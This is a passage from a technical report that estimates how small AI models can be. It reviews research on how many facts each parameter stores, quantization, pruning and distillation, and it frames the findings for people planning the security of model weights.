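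Estimating a model's size from its score is much less exact. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, but the 90% prediction interval extends about threefold in each direction. A model estimated at 70 billion parameters could have anywhere from 22 billion to 220 billion. Some models fell well outside that range. Nvidia's Nemotron, which has 70 billion parameters, was estimated at about 490 billion, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion. A model that declines to answer scores the same as one that lacks the fact, so the method underestimates the size of cautious models.

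Li also applied the method to models whose developers keep the size secret, but these estimates are too unstable to base decisions about weight security on. The April version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code had raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they presented as evidence against the original method rather than as the true size. Li's revision removed 89 questions and the penalty for wrong answers, and gives 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

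The finding about time is more robust. Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to test whether newer models recall more facts than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to +0.33), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If facts followed the densing law, by which the size needed for a given capability halves every few months, the gain would have been about 1.29 points a month. Benjamin and Lawrence tried to overturn this result in the April version by controlling for developer and model family, dropping the reference models and changing the scoring, but it held in every test.

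The lack of a detectable gain does not rule out a slow one. At the upper end of Li's interval, scores would rise by about 4 points a year, enough to cut the size needed for a given score by a factor of about 1.8 each year. The densing law would predict a factor of about 11, which the data rule out.

Li's line describes general-purpose models trained on broad collections of text, where a rare fact has to compete with everything else, so it also doesn't set a minimum size. If each of the 1,400 answers took 20 bits, they would total 28,000 bits, which would fit in 14,000 parameters at 2 bits each. The trillion-parameter models at the top of the line miss many of these questions because the facts seldom appear in training text, not because the answers take up much room. Across the 78 questions for which Li could make the comparison, the share of models that answered correctly had a correlation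 of 0.77 with the number of views of the relevant Wikipedia page.

Allen-Zhu and Li produced this competition deliberately. They filled seven eighths of the training text with biographies of so many other people that each appeared too rarely for the model to learn it. When each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When a special token marked the start of each useful biography, capacity fell by only a factor of 2. So the choice and labelling of data can change how many relevant facts a small model of a given size holds by a factor of about ten. A specialised model could be far smaller than Li's line suggests for its score.

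### Facts and procedures

Li explains the missing trend by dividing a model's parameters into three parts: one for facts, one for procedures such as reasoning and following instructions, and one for language itself. Better training can make the second and third parts more compact, but it can't compress an arbitrary fact. For example, a museum's founding year probably lies in the past 500 years, and specifying one of 500 years takes about 9 bits. The year can't be derived from other knowledge, so the model must either store those 9 bits or lack the fact. A procedure can be compressed because one short description, like the rule behind a multiplication table, covers any number of cases.

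Scores on other benchmarks fit this explanation. Li compared developers' published results for models of known size and estimated how fast scores improved at a fixed size.

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Models | Gain per month at equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions, with much reasoning | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects, with more reasoning than MMLU | 25 | 0.82 points |
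| MMLU | Academic subjects | 30 | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 points |

Models of a fixed size have improved faster on benchmarks that depend more on reasoning. The SimpleQA result comes from only ten models, and developers may have tuned their models to the better-known tests, which would exaggerate the gains on those. Still, we would expect this pattern if procedures now took fewer parameters to store and facts did not. Li also compared 30 models with and without extended reasoning. It added 2.3 points on average and made no difference in the hardest tier, so reasoning seems to help a model retrieve knowledge it has stored but not supply knowledge it lacks.

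In practice, facts and procedures can substitute for each other. A programmer who has forgotten the name of a library function can often write the function from scratch, and an engineer without a table of pipe friction can calculate the values. A chess player who memorizes an opening instead of working it out at the board is replacing a procedure with facts. So the number of facts a task requires depends on which procedures the model has.

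The 2-bit figure applies to facts, and no one has an equivalent for procedures. Existing compact models give only upper limits on the minimum size. The division at the start of this section therefore gives a minimum only for the factual part of a task. A task that is mostly procedure could have a very small minimum, and the steady gains on reasoning benchmarks suggest that developers have not reached it.

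### A worked example: a shelf of reference books

Suppose a model has to replace the reference shelf in a machine workshop, which holds 50 volumes of 600 pages each on screw threads, bearings, steels, lubricants and electric motors. If each page has 100 table entries and 400 words of text, the shelf contains 3 million entries and 12 million words. An entry with three significant digits takes about 10 bits, so the tables contain 30 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, storing them takes 15 million parameters.

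The figure of 30 million bits depends on assumptions that could easily be different. Many table entries follow from formulas. The dimensions of a standard screw thread, for example, follow from its diameter and pitch. Most workshops also use only a small part of their shelf. If the work requires a tenth of the tables, and formulas supply four fifths of the entries in that tenth, only 60,000 entries remain, or 0.6 million bits. But the text may matter too. Claude Shannon estimated in the 1950s that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter, or about 6 bits per word, so reproducing the books word for word would add 72 million bits.

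| What the model has to hold | Knowledge | Bits per parameter | Parameters | File at 16 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the tables, without entries that formulas supply | 0.6 million bits | 3.6 | 170,000 | 0.3 MB |
| All the tables | 30 million bits | 2 | 15 million | 30 MB |
| All the tables and the exact wording | 102 million bits | 1 | 102 million | 204 MB |

The number of parameters grows about 600-fold from the first row to the last. The measured capacity accounts for a factor of 3.6 and the knowledge requirement for a factor of 170. More precise measurements of bits per parameter would therefore do little to narrow the estimate. Finding out which entries a mechanic uses, and to how many digits, would help far more.

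Published estimates for larger bodies of knowledge differ just as widely. Allen-Zhu and Li put the English Wikipedia and English textbooks together at 20.5 billion words and believed that these contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit into 7 billion parameters. That is less than 0.7 bits per word. At Shannon's rate, the exact text would take about 123 billion bits and over 60 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorizing Wikidata, the structured database related to Wikipedia, would take about 1,000 billion parameters. Basareh and colleagues attribute part of this high figure to short training, since the models were still improving when the main measurements ended. The two estimates also count different things as knowledge, so neither is simply wrong.

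The amount of knowledge needed for a real task is even less certain than for the shelf, because there is no fixed set of books to count. Skilled mechanics cannot list everything they know. Some of their knowledge, such as how a worn bearing sounds, is not in any book, and they never use some of what the books contain. They can also work around what they have forgotten. A mechanic who has forgotten a tightening torque may estimate it from the size of the bolt, or tighten a spare bolt until it fails. An estimator can ask practitioners which facts they could not do without, but the list will leave out what they take for granted and include facts that a different approach would make unnecessary. A model that can search the books needs hardly any of these facts in its weights.

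Even the parameter count in the last row of the table is below that of the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 with 124 million parameters. That model could not have run a workshop, even with more room for facts. For a task within one technical field, the minimum size probably depends more on the skill to use the facts than on the facts themselves, and no one has measured how small a model can be and still have that skill.

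## Compressing a finished model with fewer bits and fewer weights

Developers usually store a new model's weights at 16 bits each, though the weights contain less information than that. Each weight in Meta's Llama 3 models holds only about 10.5 bits of information, according to *WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin et al., 2026), so a suitable compressor could make the file about a third smaller without changing any weights. Shrinking it further means altering the model, either by storing the weights less precisely (quantization) or by removing some of them (pruning). Developers have to run experiments to find out how much of the model's ability remains after either one.

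### How quantization works

The simplest method finds the largest absolute value in a group of weights and divides the range between minus and plus that value into equal steps. It then rounds each weight to the nearest whole number of steps. The file stores these whole numbers plus one step size per group, and the computer multiplies each whole number by its group's step size when it runs the model. With 4 bits the whole numbers run from −7 to 7, and with 2 bits only from −1 to 1.

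At 4 bits, with a step of 0.1, the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.08 and 0.02 are rounded to 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. At 2 bits the step is 0.7, and they become 0.7, 0, 0 and 0. A single large weight can therefore cause all the others in its group to be rounded to zero. To reduce this problem, many methods first mix the weights with a random rotation, which spreads large values evenly and can be undone later by the computer. The rotated weights follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) fairly closely.

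Better methods also take the layer's inputs into account. A layer multiplies its inputs by the weights and adds up the products, so errors in different weights can cancel. GPTQ, the most widely used method of this kind, measures these inputs by running a sample of text, called calibration data, through the model. It then rounds the weights one column at a time, adjusting the remaining columns after each one to cancel part of the error.

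### The theoretical limit for a single layer

Removing one bit doubles the step, which doubles the typical rounding error and multiplies the squared error by four. Cleverer methods cannot improve on this rate. For Gaussian weights with variance σ², the smallest possible mean squared error at R bits per weight is

D = σ² × 2^(−2R)

This comes to 0.4% of the variance at 4 bits, 1.6% at 3 bits, 6.3% at 2 bits and 25% at 1 bit. Existing codes are close to these figures. Kim notes in *NariQ* (2026) that trellis codes, which encode long runs of weights together, reach 6.9% at 2 bits. By the formula, closing that gap would save only about 0.07 bits per weight.

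Dividing the bits unevenly can reduce the error further. Some inputs to a layer vary much more than others from one token to the next, and an error in a weight does more harm if the input it multiplies varies a lot. Waterfilling, the standard solution in information theory, gives bits to the component that adds most to the output error until its contribution falls to that of the next worst, then gives bits to both, and so on until the bits run out. Components that add less than the final common level get no bits.

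Suppose we have 4 bits to divide between two components with variances of 16 and 1. Giving each component two bits leaves squared errors of 1 and 0.06, an average of 0.53. Giving three bits to the component with the larger variance and one bit to the other leaves a squared error of 0.25 in each, which cuts the average by more than half without increasing the file size.

No practical quantizer can follow this recipe exactly, because the components are mixtures of all the layer's inputs, and a description of the mixtures would take about as much space as the weights. WaterSIC gets most of the benefit by rounding one column at a time, as GPTQ does, but with a finer step for columns whose inputs vary in ways that other inputs do not predict. A lossless compressor then shortens the rounded whole numbers. Lifar and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian weights, WaterSIC uses at most 0.255 bits per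 weight more than the theoretical limit, whatever the statistics of the inputs. GPTQ uses the same step for every column, and its excess over the limit can be arbitrarily large. For a model with 27 billion parameters, 0.255 bits per weight is about 0.9 gigabytes.

The proof treats the weights as independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, which real weights only resemble. The limit is exact only for matrices with many rows and for small errors, and at 1 or 2 bits per weight the errors are not small. It also concerns only the squared error in one layer's output. A model may answer just as well when its layer outputs differ noticeably from the original, and a model with quite different weights, or fewer of them, might give the same answers, so the limit does not set a minimum size for any capability. It does mean that better codes can offer little further improvement to someone copying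 the layers of a finished model into fewer bits.

The table below shows the method's results on text prediction after brief further training of its scaling numbers. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The compressed versions of Qwen3-8B use 0.125 bits more than the first column shows.

| Bits per weight | Perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity of Qwen3-8B |
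|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.76 | 9.73 |
| 4 | 9.91 | 9.67 |
| 3 | 10.45 | 9.73 |
| 2 | 13.59 | 10.18 |
| 1 | 30.47 | not given |

Qwen3-8B had a perplexity of 57.51 when GPTQ compressed it to 2.125 bits, compared with 10.18 here. Much of the quality loss that engineers used to see at 2 bits therefore came from the method rather than the number of bits.

### What survives on long tasks

A compressed model with low perplexity may still do poorly at useful work. One 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scored 96.9% on the AIME mathematics contest, against 97.7% for the 16-bit original. But it did much worse than the original on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software engineering tasks that each take an AI agent about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes on average. In results published by the company Unsloth, it solved only 63% as many of these tasks as the original, and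 no other version that Unsloth tested at 3 bits or fewer solved more than 72% as many. An early mistake in such a long task stays in the agent's context and can cause errors in later steps.

Kim, of Nari Labs, kept the standard trellis code and changed the calibration. Many earlier methods calibrate on short pieces of web text, but Kim used recordings of the 16-bit model's own agent sessions on open-source software, leaving out every project in DeepSWE. The method makes the compressed model's predictions match the original's on the tokens the original wrote, and ignores errors in predicting the long tool outputs and file contents in between. More sensitive parts of the network get more bits. In the output layer, tokens that the model often predicts get more bits than rare ones.

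| | 16 bits | 3.0 bits | 2.5 bits | 2.0 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE tasks solved, out of 113 | 44 | 47 | 46 | 33 |
| Terminal Bench (command-line tasks) | 62.6 | 63.8 | 60.2 | 52.4 |
| AIME | 97.7% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 86.0% |
| File size | 55.6 GB | 10.1 GB | 8.4 GB | 6.8 GB |

The 55.6 gigabytes include parts for images and for faster generation that the smaller files leave out, but these make little difference to the comparison.

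The slightly higher DeepSWE counts at 3.0 and 2.5 bits are noise, since each file had only one attempt per task. On the average share of a task's new tests passed, the 2.5-bit file was 1.5 points ahead of the original, with a standard error of 3.6, so a true loss of five points would also fit the data. The 2.0-bit file was 7.3 points behind, with a standard error of 3.3. The evidence covers one model, and the comparison with earlier files is loose because Unsloth used different agent software and more attempts per task. Still, the results show that a model with this level of agentic skill can fit in 8.4 gigabytes. An estimate that treated the 63% result as typical of 3-bit storage would have set that size too high.

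Kim's 2-bit experiments also show that compression can preserve one skill better than another. An earlier 2-bit file, with scaling numbers tuned only on coding sessions, scored 77.3% on the AIME maths exam. Adding general text to the tuning data raised the score to 86.0%.

### How models fail at 2 bits

Compressed reasoning models often fail by repeating themselves. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) used GPTQ to store two Qwen3 models at 2 bits and read their reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.2% and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 65.0%. Sometimes a model repeated the same unproductive steps without reaching an answer. Other times it found an answer, often the right one, but kept checking and restating it until it ran out of tokens.

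A tester who sets a short token limit will underestimate how much damage compression has done. On a set of difficult science questions, the 16-bit version of the larger model improved as the limit rose from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The 2-bit version wrote much more but hardly improved.

Alimaskina and colleagues wrote a program that detects when the 2-bit model repeats itself, then either accepts an answer the model gave earlier or hands the problem to the 16-bit model. This raised the score from 17.2% to 74.2%. Part of the gain comes from the 16-bit model, which has to be available, so the result does not show that the smaller file is enough to reach this score. But it suggests that some of the ability that seemed lost was still in the 2-bit weights, and that the model mainly failed to stop.

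Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, examined why compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B fail to recall facts. At 4 bits, the correct answer fell in the model's ranking of possible next tokens but usually stayed in the top five. At 2 bits, its rank fell into the thousands and accuracy dropped to zero. They then copied internal signals from the 16-bit model into the compressed ones. This restored many answers in the 4-bit model, so its later layers still worked. It had almost no effect in the 2-bit model, because those layers could no longer pass the signal on. More than 30% of the values that switch the 2-bit model's neurons on or off had the wrong sign. Targeted repairs without retraining improved the 4-bit model but did not fix the 2-bit model.

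Zhou and colleagues worked mainly with GPTQ and confirmed their findings with AWQ, another common method, so the collapse is not limited to one algorithm. Quantizing to 2 bits does not always cause a collapse, though, since Kim's 2-bit model still solved three quarters as many DeepSWE tasks as the original. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, found that letting the model correct a program once after seeing how it failed made up for the entire loss in performance from 2-bit quantization. Those were shorter programming problems with immediate feedback, and a model has no similar chance to recover on tasks without it.

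### The argument that 1.58 bits is the limit

A ternary weight can be −1, 0 or 1, so it takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. Zhang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models*, argues that this is the lowest workable precision. According to the paper's main theorem, a deep enough network with more than one bit per weight can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. A network with one-bit weights of 0 or 1, however large, cannot approximate a bump that equals 1 when the input is zero, because the network always outputs 0 there. Zhang adds that the result also holds for weights of −1 and 1.

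The theorem assumes ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. It concerns what a network of unlimited depth could represent, so it can't be used to predict how well a model of a given size performs any task. The counterexample also depends on the one-bit network having only a few possible outputs at the points used in the proof. Practical one-bit formats remove that restriction by storing scaling numbers alongside the bits.

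For a simple format, 1.58 bits per weight is a natural place to stop, but a file could average fewer even if every weight had to be ternary. If 80% of the weights are zero and the rest are evenly divided between −1 and 1, a lossless compressor can store them in about 0.92 bits each. The 1-bit version of Llama-3.2-1B in the perplexity table above uses such a compressor to get below 1.58 bits, though its predictions are poor.

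Claims that a model uses one bit per weight should also be checked against the size of the whole file. *All for 1-Bit* (2026) points out that many such methods use far more than one bit per weight, because they keep important weights at higher precision or store fine-grained scales and maps of which weight belongs to which group. *LBLLM* (2026) describes a typical case that uses two bits per weight, one for the weight's value and one for its group.

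Someone with a fixed number of gigabytes also has to choose between more parameters at lower precision and fewer at higher precision, and studies disagree on the best precision. Lifar and colleagues cite one estimate below 2 bits per weight and another slightly above 3. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) looked at how well models estimate their own uncertainty and handle altered inputs, and found that 4 bits per weight gave the best results for a given total number of bits.

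Knowledge capacity is one reason to expect compression to damage models near 2 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li found that thoroughly trained models store about 2 bits of facts per parameter. By the counting bound, a model that stores this much must lose facts if it is compressed to fewer than 2 bits per weight. Few real models are likely to store that much, because most facts appear too rarely in their training text.

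### Pruning

The simplest form of pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. The space this saves is partly offset because the file must also record which weights remain. At a density of 0.8, meaning 80% of the weights remain, that record takes about 0.72 bits per original weight. A 4-bit model at this density therefore needs 0.8 × 4 + 0.72 = 3.92 bits per original weight, only 2% less than without pruning. Removing whole neurons, layers or experts avoids this overhead but gives less choice over what to remove.

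Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, measured the damage from pruning without retraining. They tested mathematics, programming and question answering by how much probability a model gave to correct reference answers. Most of their fitted results come from Pythia, a family of open models released with many intermediate training stages. Losses rose steeply once the density fell below about 0.8. For mathematics and programming, the increase followed a power law:

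increase in loss = A × ((1 − d) / 0.3)^γ

Here d is the density, γ depends on the capability, and A is the predicted increase at a density of 0.7. A varies with the model's size, amount of training and loss before pruning. Question answering followed no common curve. In each of the Pythia models used for fitting, pruning improved question answering at some densities and worsened it at others.

Capabilities also degraded unevenly in a wider group of twelve public models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. At the same compression setting, the damage differed by two orders of magnitude, and the capability that degraded most varied. An overall score is therefore weak evidence of whether a compressed model has kept a particular ability.

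The steep rise below 0.8 is a property of simple pruning, not a general limit. In their main method, Cheng and colleagues chose which weights to remove by size alone. They also tried Wanda, which takes the size of the inputs into account too. In test models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, Wanda changed the loss by at most 0.06 nats per token. (A change of 0.69 nats doubles or halves the perplexity.) The fitted coefficients do not carry over between model families. Predictions for OLMo-2, another open family, were off by 0.4 to 1.9 nats when made with Pythia's coefficients. Finding out how far a new model will shrink still requires compressing and testing it.

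### Whether the savings multiply

The reductions in file size from pruning and quantization multiply. Removing half the weights and storing the rest with a quarter of the bits shrinks the file to an eighth of its size, provided that the pruning removes whole parts of the model, so the file doesn't need to record the positions of the remaining weights. The resulting errors are harder to predict.

Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proved in *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* that pruning after quantization can do more damage than the sum of the two separate errors. If weights of 0.31 and 0.34 both round to 0.3, the rounded values no longer show which was larger, and pruning may remove the larger one. Pruning first avoids this problem. The largest weight in each group survives, so the step size stays the same and the error in the weights is at most the sum of the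 two separate errors. But a layer's output also depends on its inputs, which many systems quantize too, and the errors in the output can compound even when pruning comes first. In tests that included language models with 125 million to 8 billion parameters, combining the two methods increased the error in perplexity by up to 13%.

That penalty is modest, so some combined saving is realistic. Engineers can also search for a smaller structure and a precision together. *LLM Compression with Jointly Optimizing Architectural and Quantization choices* (2026) reports that this gives more efficient results than handling them one after the other.

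For a given amount of memory, pruning may still be the wrong choice. In July 2026, Jha compared quantization with pruning on mixture-of-experts models for programming. Quantizing the full model worked at least as well as removing experts until the memory budget forced it below 3 bits per weight, where removing experts worked better. Jha tried to overturn this result in five ways, with the criteria for failure fixed in advance, and it held each time. Kim's method, published in November, works well at 2.5 bits on a different kind of model, so the point at which pruning becomes better may now be lower.

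*Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) goes further in compressing a model. It starts from a 2-bit file of Ornith-1.5-122B, an open reasoning model with 122 billion parameters, and keeps only 64 of the 256 experts in each layer. The result is 11.62 GiB (12.5 gigabytes), about a twentieth of the 244 gigabytes the full model would take up at 16 bits. The smaller model got stuck in loops, which the paper traces to the pruning rather than the 2-bit weights. It then compares several repairs, including stopping a looping reply and retrying, and training corrections for the remaining experts.

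### Keeping one narrow skill

Pruning a model to keep one skill could give a much smaller file than pruning it to keep all its abilities. Jha's results support this up to a point. Removing half the experts from either of two coding models caused no statistically detectable loss on the main programming benchmark, and nearly all the damage fell on abilities outside programming. More aggressive pruning did cause a loss, and light retraining recovered about half of it. Jha also found that a broken model could get a better perplexity score than an intact one, so anyone who prunes for a skill has to test that skill directly.

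In most models, a skill is not confined to one removable part. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) pruned neurons from Llama-3.2-1B and then retrained it on Python code. After moderate retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed to matter least for Python, which suggests that the model had no separate set of neurons for Python. Pruning a general model was still more efficient than training a small one from scratch on the same amount of data.

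Pruning can remove most of a network when the task is simple. Michaud and colleagues took a network with 2,400 hidden neurons that recognises handwritten digits and pruned it to classify only even digits. With retraining, it reached 97% accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, about 1% of the original number. But classifying five digits is very easy, and the original network was far larger than it needed to be. The same ratio is unlikely to hold for a skill such as software engineering, which draws on language, planning and error correction.

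A narrow model may also need broad training before anyone can shrink it. In one synthetic task, a network had to combine four simple subtasks. None of 40 networks learned the combination from examples of it alone, but 27 of 40 learned it when the data also included examples of each subtask. Broad training takes more computation, but the final file can still be small.

Michaud and colleagues point to a disagreement about how these models work. If a model's abilities consist of many separate, task-specific mechanisms, it should in principle be possible to extract a few into a small file. If they all depend on one general mechanism, a strong specialist may have to be nearly as large as the generalist. The programming results fit a mixture of the two, since half the experts could be removed but the shared parts of the network had to be kept.

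### What description length can measure

Some models tolerate compression better than others. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) explains this by combining two theories. Minimum description length scores a model by the total number of bits needed to send the model and then the data encoded with its help. Singular learning theory covers models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour.

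Consider all the weight settings close to the trained one that raise the loss by no more than ε. If this region is large, coarse rounding is likely to end up inside it. As ε gets smaller, the volume of the region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. It leads to an estimate of the precision the model needs:

bits per weight ≈ (λ ÷ number of parameters) × log₂(1/ε)

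In a model where every parameter has its own effect on the loss, λ is half the number of parameters. A tolerance of 0.001 then requires about 5 bits per weight. If λ were a tenth of the number of parameters, 1 bit per weight would be enough.

Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters at many stages of training, and recorded how many quantization levels each version needed to keep the increase in loss within 0.5 nats. Over a large part of training, the number of levels needed rose linearly with λ (R² = 0.98). Both grew as training went on, so the models needed more precision the longer they trained.

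This agreement suggests that λ partly reflects how compressible a model is, but it does not yet give a dependable limit. A tolerance of 0.5 nats allows perplexity to rise by 65%, which is far too much for demanding work. The estimates of λ also depend on the settings of the estimation method and probably differ from the true values. Above all, λ is local, meaning that it describes only the region around one trained model. A different model with fewer parameters could have the same ability. Better estimates might one day show how much further a particular file could shrink, but they would not give the minimum size of a file with that ability.

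### Whether larger models compress better

Most of these experiments use models with fewer than 35 billion parameters, but the models that worry security planners may be far larger. The evidence is mixed on whether compression gets easier or harder as models grow.

Larger models mostly lose less on benchmarks when quantized. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the Qwen2.5 family. The 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 73.08% at 8 bits to 72.67% at 4 bits, while the 0.5-billion-parameter model's fell from 21.31% to 12.77%. In Alimaskina and colleagues' 2-bit tests, the 32-billion-parameter model held up much better than the 8-billion-parameter one. With WaterSIC near 2 bits, perplexity rose by about 5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 39% for the 1-billion-parameter model. The 122-billion-parameter Ornith also showed no loops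 after 2-bit quantization, though later pruning caused them.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, based on measurements inside the network. They studied how models complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to …", where the model has to retrieve "Mary". A small number of components do this retrieval. They switched off enough of these components to remove 0.5 logits (units of the model's preference for the right name) and measured how much of that loss the rest of the network made up for. The 410-million-parameter version of Pythia made up for all of it, while in the 12-billion-parameter version about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost.

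In the small model, other components normally suppress the right answer, and they suppressed it less when support for that answer weakened. They lower the preference for the right name by about 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model has less suppression to reduce. Quantizing the retrieval components or pruning components at random gave the same pattern.

The two sets of results are compatible. Gupta and colleagues compared models after equal damage to one mechanism. Ordinary quantization does not cause equal damage, and it may damage larger models less, by enough to outweigh their weaker self-repair. Gupta and colleagues' evidence also comes from older models and a single retrieval task. In tests of whole models on ordinary benchmarks, larger models have so far compressed better. The self-repair finding is still a reason not to assume that every ability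 follows the average trend.

Differences in training further complicate the comparison. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) examined open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. It found that quantization error grew mainly when developers lowered the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) near the end of training, largely regardless of how much text the model had seen. Some researchers had instead concluded that training on more text makes models harder to quantize, which would make the newest models harder to compress. The new finding suggests that a developer's training settings may matter as much as model size, and a planner usually does not know those settings for someone else's model.

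### The total saving so far

| Compression, starting from 16 bits per weight | File is smaller by a factor of | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lossless compression of Llama 3 weights | 1.5 | Everything |
| Kim, 2.5 bits, 27 billion parameters | 6.4 | Scores level with the original on long agentic tasks |
| Kim, 2.0 bits, same model | 8 | Three quarters as many DeepSWE tasks |
| *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, 2 bits and a quarter of the experts, 122 billion parameters | 20 | A model that loops and needs repair |

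Compression has been shown to make a model about 6 times smaller while keeping its general abilities. If the model only needs to program, removing half the experts as well might almost double that factor to around 12. This assumes that the errors from removing experts and from storing weights in fewer bits do not compound, and no result described here tests the two together at 2.5 bits. If the developer already stores the weights at 8 bits, going down to 2.5 makes the file only 3.2 times smaller.

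A trillion-parameter model takes up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 310 at 2.5 bits. Even compressing it by a factor of 20 would leave 100 gigabytes. On present evidence, compressing a finished trillion-parameter model therefore cannot fit its abilities into a laptop-scale file of a few gigabytes. Fitting them into a file that small would require a model with far fewer parameters to begin with.

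## Training a small model from a large one

Distillation trains a small student model on a larger teacher's outputs. It is the usual way to build a model that has few parameters from the start but keeps many of the teacher's abilities. The size difference can far exceed the factor of 20 that the most aggressive compression reached. *CoTranslator* (2026), for example, uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, as the main teacher for students with 4 to 8 billion, or 200 to 400 times fewer.

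Quantization and pruning start from the large model's weights and have to preserve what those weights do. A student model has new weights, often in a different design, and only its outputs have to resemble the teacher's. The limits on rounding a given set of weights therefore do not apply to it. The counting bound still applies, so a student cannot hold more facts than fit in its file.

### What the student learns from

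In ordinary training, a model sees a text such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and learns to give "Canberra" a higher probability in that position. A teacher can supply more information. It gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, perhaps 90% for "Canberra", 6% for "Sydney" and almost nothing for "bicycle", and training moves the student's probabilities towards these. For each position, training tries to minimise

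loss = −Σ p(a) × log q(a)

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

Storing the teacher's probabilities takes a lot of space. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) calculated that they take about 129 kilobytes per position with a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens. Keeping only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens raised the student's loss by 0.11 nats. When the researchers also trained the student on the real next token, its loss stayed within 0.01 nats of full distillation.

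Developers can also collect the teacher's written answers and train the student on them as ordinary text. This requires no access to the teacher's probabilities, so it works even when developers can reach the teacher only through a public interface. If the teacher is a reasoning model, the text usually includes a reasoning trace, the steps the model writes before its answer.

On-policy distillation combines the two approaches. The student writes an answer, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each position in that answer. Training then corrects the student's own mistakes, which may never appear in the teacher's solutions.

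### The distillation scaling law

Busbridge and colleagues fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs so that they could predict a student's quality before training it. The students and teachers had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and were trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The researchers measured quality by the loss in predicting real text, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10.

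The formula has three main variables: the student's number of parameters N_S, the number of tokens D_S it trains on, and the teacher's loss L_T. The teacher's size and training data matter only through their effect on its loss. In words, the student's loss equals the teacher's loss plus a gap. The gap shrinks as the student gets more parameters or data, and grows as the teacher pulls ahead of what the student could achieve alone. In symbols:

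L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

Here L̃_S is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. The predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses.

With unlimited parameters and data, the last bracket falls to zero and the student matches its teacher. If the teacher's outputs are random, the student's will be too, however large the student is. Under the formula, a student never does better than its teacher, but in the experiments some students that were larger than their teachers did.

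With unlimited data and the best possible teacher, a small student reaches the same loss as it would through ordinary training on unlimited data, about 2.38 for a student with 198 million parameters. This is the case most relevant to minimum size. Distillation can bring the student close to this limit with less data, but it does not lower the limit. Busbridge and colleagues explain that a teacher changes how the student learns but not which functions a network of that size can represent.

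This limit is a pattern measured in one network design and one collection of text. It describes average prediction quality across the web, so it does not set a minimum size for a particular skill. For instance, a student model trained only to plan train journeys needs no parameters for predicting recipes or football reports.

### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

Improving the teacher helps the student only up to a point, after which the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The fitted constants give the following losses for a student with 198 million parameters trained on 128 billion tokens. The second column is the approximate size of a teacher that reaches the stated loss after ordinary training on 20 tokens per parameter.

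| Teacher's loss | Approximate teacher size | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher (ordinary training) | – | 2.484 |
| 2.4 | 0.9 billion | 2.480 |
| 2.2 | 2.4 billion | 2.452 |
| 2.0 | 7.8 billion | 2.468 |

The most helpful of these teachers lowers the student's perplexity from 12.0 to 11.6, and the next stronger teacher lowers it by only half as much. These differences are about the size of the formula's prediction error, but the capacity gap also appeared directly in the training runs.

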